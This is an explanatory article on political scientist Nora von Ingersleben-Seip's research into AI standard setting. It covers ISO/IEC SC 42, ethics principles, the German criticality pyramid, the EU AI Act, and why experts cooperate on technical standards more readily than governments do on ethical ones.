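# Nora von Ingersleben-Seip on AI standards and international cooperation

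## Her career and the organisations she studies

Nora von Ingersleben-Seip is a political scientist who studies how governments, companies and international organisations make rules for digital technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI). She is Assistant Professor of Public Policy and Innovation at Leiden University in the Netherlands. Much of her work concerns standards, the published documents in which experts or governments set out agreed requirements, definitions or methods. Her best-known article, *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (2023), describes how technical experts from rival countries readily work together on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones.

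### From technology companies to technology policy

She came to the subject from business. Her Leiden University staff profile, *Nora von Ingersleben-Seip*, lists an MBA from INSEAD, a business school, and a doctorate with distinction in international political economy from the Technical University of Munich. An older author profile at The Conversation, *Nora von Ingersleben-Seip*, adds a master's degree in international relations from the London School of Economics and two jobs in Asia. She was managing director for Thailand at Ematic Solutions, an AI start-up, and ran online marketing and business intelligence at Eatigo, a restaurant reservation platform.

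Her earliest listed publication came out of TRIGGER (Trends in Global Governance and Europe's Role), a project with 14 partners that the EU funded from 2019 to 2022. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the project aimed to give EU institutions knowledge and tools to gain influence in global governance. One strand dealt with technology and developed policy recommendations on open-source standards, blockchain and AI, according to IRGC's *Digital technology and EU governance (2019-2022)*.

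Von Ingersleben-Seip wrote the project's 2020 report on open standards and open-source software with Tim Büthe, a political scientist in Munich. Büthe had earlier published *The New Global Rulers* (2011) with Walter Mattli, a book on how private bodies came to regulate parts of the world economy. According to the list of outputs in CORDIS's *TRends In Global Governance and Europe's Role*, the report covers the existing ways of governing both, the EU's initiatives, and the effects on innovation and competition. An open standard is, roughly, one that anyone may read and build on, and open-source software is code that anyone may inspect, change and reuse. Both affect market power. For example, a company that owns the specification for a file format or a connection can decide which rivals may use it.

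Her dissertation, *From Rule-Taker to Rule-Maker*, examined how the EU's role in governing digital technologies had changed. In a conference paper of the same name, von Ingersleben-Seip traces the change through open-source software, open standards, digital platforms and AI. She finds that over three decades the EU moved from relying on competition policy (action against companies that abuse their market position) to a deliberate industrial policy for technology. In her account, the EU wanted to take back decisions that had passed to the United States, China and the dominant platform companies.

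Her next post, as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam, dealt with whether European rules work when the largest AI companies are elsewhere. She worked on RegulAite, a project on EU rules for AI that the Dutch research council NWO funds through a Vici grant. Daniel Mügge, the political economist who leads the project, told AISSR (2022), the university's social science institute, that how well such rules work depends on developments in the rest of the world. According to The Conversation, her part was to find out how and when the EU should work with China on designing and enforcing AI rules.

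The University of Amsterdam lists five works of hers between 2020 and 2025. They include the report with Büthe and the 2023 article, which is the only one with AI standards in its title. She is also the fifth author, with Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues, of *Governing AI* (2022), the introduction to a journal issue on AI governance. The other two works are from 2025. One is an article on American, Chinese and European policy towards the metaverse. *Old tools for the new economy?*, a competition law paper with Z. Georgieva, is about how to judge whether a company has shut rivals out of a data-driven market, and what remedy to choose.

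### How a draft becomes a standard

Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law or a contract refers to it. Standards are useful because they let people who have never met make compatible choices. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) distinguishes product specifications, which might cover how robust an AI system has to be or how it should fail, from process specifications, which cover how an organisation researches, develops and deploys such systems.

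Definitions of "standard" vary. *A Landscape Analysis of Standardisation in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* reserves the word for the output of bodies formally recognised through treaties or regulation, and calls the output of other groups "specifications". Others use it more loosely. Büthe and colleagues, for instance, take up Mark Nitzberg and John Zysman's argument that the biggest platform companies' practices become de facto standards without a committee or vote.

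The most important committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental organisation in Geneva whose members are national standards bodies, one per country. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is its counterpart for electrical technology. The two run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, and SC 42 is its subcommittee for AI. JTC 1 resolved to create SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok, the parent organisations considered the proposal in November 2017, and the subcommittee first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

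A standard begins there as a proposal. The participating countries vote on whether to take on the project, and enough of them have to name experts for it. A working group then writes a draft under a project editor. National bodies send in comments, the group works through them, and the text goes out again. The committee's members see it first as a committee draft. Later all the national bodies receive a draft international standard, which passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO describes the goal as consensus, which doesn't require unanimity but does mean that nobody important has a sustained objection on a matter of substance.

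ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terminology, went through this process. Wei Wei, from Germany, was its project editor, and ISO and IEC published it in July 2022 after several years of meetings. It defines an AI system, in essence, as an engineered system that produces outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A definition determines which products a rule covers, and later documents can build on it without reopening the argument. NorwAI's *ISO/IEC standardization of AI* lists developing other standards as one use of ISO/IEC 22989, and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI within an organisation, relies on its vocabulary. In April 2023 the committee backed a request to make ISO/IEC 22989 free, although ISO normally sells its standards.

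### How a voluntary document gains force

The simplest pressure to follow a standard is commercial. If customers and suppliers already use a standard, a company that ignores it makes its products harder to sell. Buyers, including governments, can also demand a certificate of compliance in their contracts. SC 42 prepared for this by agreeing in late 2022 to ballot a project on requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, as a companion to ISO/IEC 42001.

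Cihon argues, however, that market forces will not spread standards for fundamental research and other activities far from any transaction, where no customer asks for a certificate. This is a serious limit for anyone who hopes standards will make the development of advanced AI safer, since much of the relevant work happens inside laboratories before there is a product.

Law can supply the missing pressure to follow standards. Sometimes legislators write a standard into the statute. Clingendael's *The strategic reach of technical standards* describes how a 2022 EU directive required USB-C charging ports on devices such as smartphones and tablets from 2024 and on laptops from 2026. The EU more often uses harmonised standards. The European Commission requests these from a European standards body, and once the Official Journal cites one, products that meet it are presumed to comply with the law.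 A company may choose not to use the standard, but it then has to show compliance by other means. Trade law adds to the pressure, because the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges members, with some exceptions, to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards.

Governments know that all this gives standards committees a good deal of power. *European standardization in flux* (2026) describes the EU as facing a dilemma on AI, because it has strong reasons to hand detailed technical rule-making to private bodies, but the details are too political for it to risk losing control of them.

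A standard may also shape law before any law refers to it. In *Global Standard-Setting for Artificial Intelligence*, Bello y Villarino (2023) uses the term "para-regulation" for norms that are not law but provide a basis for later law, and he regards ISO/IEC 22989 as a prime example. He also considers it the only global text that international efforts on AI rules had produced. Both claims seem somewhat too strong. UNESCO's member states had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics eight months before the standard appeared. The definition of an AI system in the EU's 2024 AI Act followed the wording of the OECD, an organisation of governments, more closely than that of ISO and IEC. He also thinks that representation and decision-making in these committees are far from ideal for texts with such influence, and this point is harder to dismiss.

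### Who sits in the room

The organisations von Ingersleben-Seip studies differ most in their membership. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association that also publishes standards. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and the OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, are intergovernmental organisations, whose members are states.

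| Organisation | Who takes part | Who votes | What it produces on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Experts from national delegations | National standards bodies, one vote each | International standards and technical reports, such as ISO/IEC 22989 |
| IEEE | Individuals in some projects, companies and other organisations in others | Each individual or each organisation in the ballot group; approval takes 75% | Standards such as IEEE 7000 (2021), a process for handling ethical concerns in system design |
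| UNESCO | Governments of nearly all countries | Member states, one vote each; a simple majority can pass a recommendation | The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021), not legally binding |
| OECD | Governments of mostly wealthy democracies; China is not a member | Member countries, by mutual agreement | The AI Principles (2019), not legally binding |

National delegations to SC 42 are distinct from governments, but the distinction between experts and governments is blurred, more so for some countries than for others. The American member is the American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit organisation. The Chinese member is the Standardization Administration of China, a state agency, but Chinese experts often come from companies. Junhua Zhu, writing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, describes Chinese AI standardisation as led by enterprises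 and guided by the state.

The committee has been fairly international from early on. In December 2020, when SC 42 had published only six standards, ISO counted 31 participating and 16 observing members. The United States holds the secretariat and, until the end of 2027, the chair. In the November 2024 list of officers, the heads of the five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China, so both American and Chinese experts help run the committee.

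Clingendael finds that corporate actors dominate many standardisation processes and that civil society plays little part in them. Lorenz (2021), in *AI Standardization and Foreign Policy*, observed that European foreign policy makers dealt with AI at the United Nations and the OECD but were absent from technical standardisation. When a country looks cooperative in one organisation and stubborn in another, this may be partly because it has sent people with different employers and instructions to each.

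IEEE, UNESCO and the OECD have liaison status with SC 42, according to ISO. This status gives them access to the committee's documents but not a vote. UNESCO gained it in late 2022.

An organisation's membership also doesn't determine what it works on. In 2019 Cihon found that ISO concentrated on standards for market efficiency and IEEE on ethical concerns, even though IEEE's participants are engineers and companies rather than governments. SC 42 has since done some work on ethics too. It has produced a technical report on ethical and societal concerns, and in April 2023 it agreed to ballot new projects on addressing those concerns and on human oversight of AI systems. These cases don't fit a simple division in which technical experts write technical standards and governments write ethical ones. They also make it possible to ask whether cooperation depends on who is negotiating or on what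 they are negotiating about.

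## AI ethics principles and their limits, 2022

By 2022, companies, ministries and professional associations had published dozens of guidelines on AI ethics, and most of them named the same few values. Von Ingersleben-Seip and four co-authors considered what this apparent agreement was worth in their introduction to a special issue of the *Journal of European Public Policy*. She wrote it with Tim Büthe (the corresponding author), Christian Djeffal, Christoph Lütge and Sabine Maasen, and the arguments belong to all five.

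Büthe and colleagues compare governing AI to herding cats because AI systems learn and adapt on their own, and increasingly do so faster than people can. Lawmakers struggle to foresee the problems of any new technology, and AI makes this harder because it changes quickly and has so many uses. Büthe and colleagues conclude that ethics and governance need attention at the same time.

### Five principles in 84 documents

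The authors see a near-global consensus on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. They base this on *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena of ETH Zurich.

No database of AI guidelines existed, so the reviewers searched by hand. They found 27 documents through four web pages that collect links, 28 more through Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and another 17 through the references in those documents. They watched for new publications until 23 April 2019 and found 12 more, for a total of 84. One researcher then tagged every relevant passage, and two researchers sorted the tags that concerned ethics into eleven principles.

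No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, privacy in 47, and beneficence, or doing good, in 41.

These are counts of mentions, and the categories are broad. "Transparency" covers both explaining a decision and disclosing that a company uses AI. Some documents called for developers to reveal their source code, and others their investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom and what they apply to, and how to put them into practice. The principles can also conflict. For example, removing bias may require larger and more varied datasets, but privacy may require giving people more control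 over their data.

Other reviews support these mixed findings. A Council of Europe (2020) study of 116 documents found growing agreement on the same five principles but sharp disagreement over what to do in practice. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, which covers 112 documents from 25 countries, emphasises the differences between the three sectors.

"Near-global" is the weaker half of the authors' claim. American and British organisations issued 34 of the 84 documents reviewed, and none came from a Chinese issuer. African and South American countries appear only through international bodies. The reviewers included only texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. One reviewer warned in *Who should write the rules for AI?*, an article in Science|Business, that later regulations and treaties might not take account of regions that had published nothing. Büthe and colleagues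 acknowledge in a note that organisations from the Global North have been much more visible in these debates. The review therefore can't establish that the American and Chinese governments agree on AI ethics. Even if both endorsed fairness, they could still refuse to sign a common text that defined it.

### Why principles are not enough

The authors still think principles are useful, especially when nobody can predict what an application will do and no law covers it yet. A developer in that position can ask who might be harmed, whether those people would know, and who would be held responsible.

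Büthe and colleagues point out that companies find very abstract principles hard to build into their business. They add that most major developers and users of AI had made only vague commitments, with Google, Microsoft and Daimler among the few exceptions. They take this judgement from an earlier paper by Lütge, one of the five co-authors, and give no count of their own in the introduction.

The authors think start-ups are even less likely to adopt ethical principles, because a young company has to survive the next few months and the rewards of ethical conduct usually come later. They don't think founders care less about the common good. A large technology firm that shares data with a start-up can oblige it to follow ethical principles, but the start-up may have to hand over valuable information in return, which can weaken competition.

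They propose writing more specific rules for particular uses, starting with fields where AI is already fairly well established. In the car industry, for instance, they want regulators to decide when an override is legitimate and what counts as a "safe condition" for a self-driving vehicle. They expect many companies to welcome such binding rules, because manufacturers could then concentrate on development instead of working out their own rules.

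Later events complicate this expectation. European banks were pleased when the EU was about to postpone its rules for high-risk AI, as Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. But a company can want clear rules and still be glad of more time to meet them, especially while the technical standards that would explain how to comply are unfinished. The banks' reaction is evidence against the idea that business welcomes regulation in general, but the paper's claim was weaker than that.

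### The criticality pyramid

Büthe and colleagues suggest "hard" rules, meaning laws and regulations, for critical decisions and applications, and "soft" rules such as ethics codes for the rest. To separate the two, they point to the "criticality pyramid" of Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body set up by the federal government in July 2018. In its opinion of 23 October 2019 (BfDI, *Opinion of the Data Ethics Commission*, 2019), the commission insisted that regulation "cannot be replaced by ethical principles".

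The Data Ethics Commission (2019) sorts applications into five levels by how severe and how likely the possible harm is. Severity depends on which rights are at stake, how badly individuals could suffer, and how many people the system affects. Likelihood depends partly on the software's role in the decision and on whether anyone can reverse the effects.

| Level | Potential for harm | Measures |
|---|---|---|
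| 1 | None or negligible | Nothing beyond the ordinary quality requirements for products |
| 2 | Some | Published risk assessment, transparency duties, checks after the fact |
| 3 | Regular or significant | The above, and possibly approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | The above, and possibly a live connection through which a regulator can monitor the system |
| 5 | Untenable | Complete or partial ban |

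Software that helps an employer decide whom to interview would belong at Level 1 if it only listed applications in order of arrival, because it could hardly hurt anyone. If it scored each applicant and a recruiter still read every application, Level 2 seems right, because the software could discriminate but a person could notice and correct it. The employer would then have to tell applicants about the software and publish a risk assessment.

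The program could be classed as Level 3 if recruiters look only at the twenty highest scores. The commission calls such decisions "algorithm-driven" because the software has narrowed people's choices. If many employers buy the same program, an applicant it underrates may lose dozens of chances at once. The program might reach Level 4 if a national agency let it reject candidates for all public jobs with no human decision. A version that relied on total surveillance of candidates' private lives might be banned.

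The code could be nearly identical at several of these levels, with only the employer's use of it changing. This is why the pyramid appeals to authors who want rules for particular uses. Regulators must still make the difficult judgement of where "some" harm becomes "significant" harm. Whether our employer may need a licence depends on that line, and two reasonable regulators could draw it differently.

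The pyramid also involves more law than the paper's distinction suggests. The commission wants a legally required risk assessment from Level 2 upwards, so an ethics code alone would be enough only at the lowest level.

The commission recommended putting its scheme into an EU regulation, and the EU's AI Act later took a similar form. According to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, the law has four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. CV-sorting software for recruitment and credit scoring that can prevent somebody from getting a loan are one level lower, under "high risk".

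### Doubts about explainable AI

Büthe and colleagues think the phrase "explainable AI" covers demands that differ greatly in difficulty. Many writers on AI governance treat explainable AI as the answer when an applicant wants to know why software rejected them.

A modest demand is that experts be able to explain how an algorithm works, perhaps in language that lay people understand. Researchers can sometimes reconstruct afterwards how a system reached a particular result, but they rarely do because it takes a lot of effort and money.

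The authors call it misleading to expect, as people often do, that understanding an algorithm will let them predict its decisions. Many systems search for solutions in ways that don't guarantee the same result each time, and a system that keeps learning may change its answer after a very small change in the data.

The most ambitious version would have a person follow every step in real time and approve the result before anyone acts on it. This would make the system as slow as its reviewer and remove much of the reason for using it.

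The authors suggest that legitimate AI may not need such strong forms of explanation. Most people don't understand how their water supply works, but leave it to experts who can be held to account if things go wrong. A survey experiment by Sönke Ehret in the same journal issue gives this some support. Participants in Chile, China, Germany, India and the United Kingdom compared pairs of algorithms and chose which to prohibit. They disliked systems that even outside experts could not understand, but only the British clearly preferred an algorithm that everyone could easily understand to one that only experts could explain. The samples were modest and the participants had volunteered, so the differences between countries are tentative.

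The comparison with water has a weakness. A laboratory can test tap water against agreed limits, and bad water soon makes people ill. But a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether the software treated her unfairly, and nobody else can without examining the decision. The modest kind of explanation matters most here. The Data Ethics Commission wanted operators in some cases to give affected people concrete reasons for an individual decision, and it recommended public funding for explainability research. Both proposals are consistent with the authors' argument.

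Leaving the final decision to a person isn't a complete safeguard either. The authors worry that people will trust a fast and confident system too much and so take greater risks. They cite the double hulls that the United States required on new oil tankers after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989. Some shipping companies or captains responded to the extra protection by going faster, and much of the hoped-for environmental benefit was lost.

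### Regulating uses or regulating models

Near the end of their introduction, Büthe and colleagues propose that governments might do better to regulate what people do with AI than the technology itself. Their example is health data. Many countries tightly restrict its collection and analysis, partly because insurers could use personal risk profiles to refuse people cover. These restrictions also hold back research on rare diseases and early warning of epidemics. Büthe and colleagues would consider loosening them and vigorously enforcing a ban on abuses such as denying someone insurance or a job on health grounds. Public subsidies might help insurers cover high-risk customers.

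They proposed this as a direction for research. The proposal assumed a definition of AI that covers systems handling "well-specified, albeit possibly quite complex tasks", which they limited to the technology of the time. The article appeared online on 4 November 2022, less than four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The assumption no longer holds. One general-purpose model can now screen job applications, write software, give medical information and work as an agent on long assignments with little human direction. Its developer can't list all the uses in advance. A small company that builds a recruitment tool on such a model has no practical way to inspect how the developer trained the model, and a flaw in it may reappear in thousands of products. It makes sense to put some duties on the developer, who is best placed to find and fix the flaw.

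EU lawmakers came to a similar view. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by risk, and Parliament and the member states' governments later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, describes the Act as regulating systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability.

Developers of general-purpose models have had transparency and copyright duties since 2 August 2025, but they have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), developers of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (a measure of total computation), must also notify the Commission and ensure that these models are safe and secure.

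The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 to delay its rules for high-risk systems. The rules for listed uses, including recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has only given itself more time.

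In December 2026, a company that develops a large language model already has duties under the Act, but a company that turns the model into CV-sorting software doesn't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. This is nearly the reverse of what Büthe and colleagues recommended.

They could reasonably reply that an employer who uses a model to reject an applicant unfairly harms her, whatever else the model can do. A ban on discriminatory hiring works the same way for a spreadsheet, a simple scoring program and a general-purpose model, and it doesn't need rewriting when the technology changes. A computing threshold becomes outdated much faster, because better methods can produce an equally capable model with less computation. They also wrote that governance would have to deal with both general and specific challenges, so rules for models don't contradict their position. The list of banned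 practices, the part of the Act closest to their proposal, was among the first to apply, in February 2025. In 2026, while postponing the high-risk rules, lawmakers added a ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

This reply seems convincing for harms like discrimination, where a court can identify who misused the system and order a remedy. It is less convincing when the damage is too large to repair or when nobody intended an abuse. An AI agent might cause harm while carrying out an innocent instruction, and a law that punishes abuse would then have no obvious culprit. The European Commission described its regulatory thinking on AI agents as "only preliminary" in an FAQ that was online in April 2026.

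## Why experts cooperate on AI standards when governments do not

EU lawmakers can settle such questions for the European market, but nobody can legislate for Europe, the United States and China together. Shared rules have to come from agreements between governments or from standards that companies choose to follow. In *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, von Ingersleben-Seip tries to explain why technical experts from rival countries cooperate on AI standards much more readily than their governments cooperate on AI ethics. The article appeared online in January 2023 and in the September issue of the Review of Policy Research. This account is based on its abstract, the summary in the 2022 introduction she wrote with Büthe and others, and later papers that discuss it.

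### How little governments cooperate

Later authors have cited the article for both the cooperation and the competition it describes. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, cites it for ISO and IEC's success in getting countries to collaborate on technical AI standards. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, cites it for the competition. He thinks governments, companies and standards bodies may really be competing to define responsible AI, though they all claim to serve the public interest.

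Büthe and colleagues cite UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence as an example of weak cooperation between governments. UNESCO's members adopted it in November 2021, and UNESCO promoted it as the first global agreement on AI ethics. Büthe and colleagues call it "not truly global" because the United States is not a signatory. They think the absence of a major AI power had limited its impact up to 2022.

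This example seems weaker than they suggest. All 193 member states, including China, adopted the Recommendation. The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 for reasons unrelated to AI, so its absence is little evidence of which ethical rules it would accept. As a counter-example, the leaders of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, committed in 2019 to AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

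Governments can evidently agree on AI ethics when a text is general and binds nobody. This doesn't contradict von Ingersleben-Seip, who claims only that governments are much less willing to cooperate than experts are. The 2022 introduction is about "meaningful" agreements, which it describes as hard to imagine beyond small groups of countries because governments want such different things from AI. It also describes one possible future in which rival blocs share a technical infrastructure while their applications and content diverge widely, which would repeat her pattern on a much larger scale.

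### Actors, issues and games

Von Ingersleben-Seip explains the pattern with three variables: an organisation's members, the issues it works on, and the "games" its members play when they try to set standards. She presumably uses "games" to mean strategic situations, in which each side's best choice depends on what the other side does, since the Chinese version of the abstract for *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* uses the game theory term. She reports that her empirical analysis, which she calls preliminary, supports a role for all three variables. The abstract doesn't explain how each one works, but other research suggests some plausible mechanisms.

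People in standards bodies have habits and incentives that favour agreement. Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* They describe standards bodies as technocratic institutions where delegates have to express disagreements in technical terms, so a delegate can't block a draft just because a government dislikes it. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, which suggests that much of the work falls to people who already know each other. Some interviewees also said that large technology companies place experts in several national committees, so delegates from two countries may have the same employer.

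The experts probably agree partly because the people most likely to object can't afford to attend. One interviewee contrasted people who work on standards 80 hours a week, on generous pay from large technology companies, with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Countries from the Global South often abstain from votes.

Büthe and colleagues note that many governments were trying to make their countries less dependent on rivals' technology. China, for instance, had increased its investment in AI chips, computing power and data platforms amid trade friction with the United States. Such a government may reject a rule that helps its own companies if the rule helps a rival's companies more.

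Only some disagreements have a technical solution. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that standards come from a field where people could point to a measurement and a metric, while fairness raises the question of "under which circumstances". American regulators, for example, have a "four-fifths rule", under which a selection rate for a protected group below 80% of the most favoured group's rate may indicate discrimination. If an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is a warning sign. If it hires 42 women instead, their rate is 84% of the men's, which is above the threshold.

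Engineers in any country can do this calculation, but more testing can't resolve a conflict between a standard and national law. Another interviewee said that deploying a standard that followed the rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom because of the country's equality laws.

### Two illustrative games

The two games below illustrate the third variable. They don't come from von Ingersleben-Seip's article. In both, an American side prefers option X and a Chinese side prefers option Y. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

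Suppose first that experts have to choose a format for reporting the results of AI tests.

| Reporting format | China adopts X | China adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| **United States adopts X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **United States adopts Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

This is a coordination game, in which each side gains from making the same choice as the other, though they disagree on which choice is best. If both adopt X, neither wants to switch alone, since the Americans would fall from 3 to 0 and the Chinese from 2 to 0. The same is true if both adopt Y. They may argue hard over the format, but the side that loses the argument still gets 2, compared with 0 if they choose different formats.

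A committee is very useful here because it lets the two sides talk before they choose. If they had to choose at the same time without talking, in one equilibrium each would pick its favourite with 60% probability. They would then match only 48% of the time and earn 1.2 each on average, less than either could get by accepting the other's favourite. Experts who meet regularly can also take turns, choosing X for one standard and Y for the next, and average 2.5 each.

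Shipping containers have a similar history. In *The Politics of International Standardization*, a dissertation on ISO, Bjørkholt (2025) recounts how early containers varied in size, so one company's boxes might not fit another's ships, trucks or trains. ISO's committee settled on lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet. The pioneering companies used 24 and 35 feet, so they faced substantial conversion costs. The committee also chose the American design for the corner fittings after a bitter dispute over patents. But shippers could now send a container from Kansas City to Kuala Lumpur with some confidence that the equipment along the way would handle it.

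Now suppose that two governments are negotiating an ethical rule, perhaps on how police may use facial recognition.

| Ethical rule | China adopts X | China adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| **United States adopts X** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **United States adopts Y** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The Americans do better with X whatever the Chinese do. They get 3 instead of 0 if China adopts X, and 2 instead of 1 if China adopts Y. By the same reasoning, the Chinese always do better with Y. So each government keeps its own rule, and both get 2.

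Better diplomacy wouldn't change this result, because no agreement would make both sides better off than they already are. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, both sides would gain if they could trust each other, so inspections or penalties can help. Compensation wouldn't help here either. The United States would gain 1 if China accepted X, but China would lose 1, so covering China's loss would use up the entire US gain.

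The result changes if a common rule brings large enough benefits of its own. Suppose it adds 1.5 to each side's payoff, perhaps because companies no longer have to build two versions of a product. If both adopt X, the payoffs are now 4.5 and 2.5, so China prefers accepting X to keeping its own rule, which gives it 2. The governments are then in a coordination game like the experts', and the only obstacle is agreeing on which rule to choose.

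Real AI standards may not resemble the first game. Roberts and Ziosi point out that AI "is not like a rail gauge", because trains need matching tracks but different companies' AI systems mostly don't need to connect. Most of the effort on AI standards goes into making systems safer and more ethical, or into reconciling different countries' rules. They report that companies such as OpenAI are largely absent from standards committees, partly because their products work without these standards. So a payoff of zero for failing to agree looks too low for many AI standards.

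The best reply is that coordination still brings smaller gains. A shared vocabulary is only useful if others use it too, and a company would rather prepare for one kind of audit than for ten. Another possible explanation is that experts agree easily because hardly anyone has to follow the standards, and Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees did report low adoption of most international AI standards. But this doesn't fully explain why experts and governments differ, because UNESCO's Recommendation isn't binding either.

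### Her case for shared standards

Von Ingersleben-Seip considers shared standards vital for any global framework for governing AI. She expects such a framework to lower transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, agreeing on terms and checking that everyone keeps to them. A company that sells recruitment software in five countries may now need five sets of documents and five legal opinions. With a shared standard, it could do much of this work once.

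She also argues that global frameworks make AI systems that threaten human rights and fundamental freedoms less likely to emerge. The abstract doesn't give the mechanism, but one possibility is that developers would find it harder to escape strict rules by moving elsewhere. Buyers in countries without AI laws could also ask for the same safeguards as everyone else.

The argument about costs is stronger than the one about human rights, because almost any common standard saves some duplicated work. Whether a standard protects human rights depends on what it contains, and a weak one could spread bad practice. The human rights argument is weaker still under her own theory, in which experts cooperate most readily on technical standards, which mainly lower costs, while governments hold back on the ethical standards that would do more for human rights.

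### Separating actors from issues

Von Ingersleben-Seip mainly contrasts experts dealing with technical issues and governments dealing with ethical ones. Because both the negotiators and the issues differ, the contrast can't show which of them produces the cooperation. Diplomats might agree just as readily on a technical issue such as file formats, and engineers might disagree just as much about an ethical one such as surveillance.

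Von Ingersleben-Seip's best reply would be to look for expert bodies that work on ethics, such as SC 42, and intergovernmental bodies that write technical standards, such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which is part of the UN system.

| | Technical issues | Ethical issues |
|---|---|---|
| **Mainly experts** | SC 42 on terminology: ready cooperation | SC 42 on bias: agreement, but on bias as a problem of accuracy |
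| **Mainly governments** | ITU: a more politicised setting, which some major American companies have left | UNESCO on AI ethics: adoption without the United States |

The ITU offers some evidence that actors matter even when the issues are technical. Fort describes the ITU as more politicised than ISO and IEC, and reports criticism that its weak procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the ITU also handles issues that few people would call purely technical, such as facial recognition. Tripathi (2025), in *Geopolitics of AI Standardisation and its Impact on Fundamental Rights*, a master's thesis based on documents, devotes a chapter to China's efforts on facial recognition standards there.

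SC 42's work on bias suggests that cooperation also depends on the issue, since the experts agreed on a narrower question than the one that divides governments. SC 42's 2021 technical report treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and, according to Roberts and Ziosi, doesn't deal directly with fairness.

Four cases are too few to determine how much each variable contributes, and the organisations also differ in voting rules, age and the companies that take part. A stronger test would follow one issue, such as facial recognition, through an expert body and an intergovernmental one at the same time. On present evidence, both variables probably matter, and the issue probably plays some part in determining which actors take an interest.

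### Values in a technical standard

A more serious objection is that technical and ethical standards may not be separable. In an article from the University of Oslo, Bjørkholt said that standards can offer an alternative platform for international cooperation because they deal with technical solutions rather than political negotiations. Yet she argues in her dissertation that standardisation is ultimately political. Tripathi goes further, seeing standards bodies as places where states try to build their values into technology. If they are right, experts who seem to be cooperating on technical matters may already be making ethical choices for everyone else.

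ISO/IEC 42001 is a good test because SC 42 wrote it and it is full of ethical language. The IEC (2023) calls it the first standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control its use of AI. In its description of the standard, ISO lists "ethical AI principles" among the core components, including fairness, inclusivity and the avoidance of bias. The standard's text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), also refers to fairness, safety and transparency.

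An organisation that adopts the standard starts with an AI policy from its top management. It sets criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and assesses what its AI systems could do to individuals, societies and the organisation itself. It then chooses measures to reduce the risks and compares them with a list in an annex, which has 38 controls according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). The organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing. Designated managers must approve any remaining risk, and the organisation must audit itself at planned intervals.

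These requirements do reflect values. An organisation could in principle manage AI purely for profit, and a standard that makes it consider harm to outsiders rejects that approach. Based on his analysis of more than 500 AI standards, Schiff worries that attempts to put fairness or well-being into technical terms can obscure political and social disagreements.

The best defence of von Ingersleben-Seip's distinction is that ISO/IEC 42001 calls for ethical judgements but mostly leaves organisations to make them. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* points out that the definition of unacceptable risk has to come from context, contract or law. The standard lists culture, values and ethics among the external circumstances an organisation may need to consider. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) reports that another SC 42 document is expressly not meant to advocate any specific set of values.

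Two companies that sell software for ranking job applicants could set different limits on the gap between men's and women's selection rates, one at 10% and the other at 30%. If the law where each operates allows its limit, both could set up the required procedures and obtain a certificate. American and Chinese experts can support the same text because neither country has to adopt the other's view of what is acceptable.

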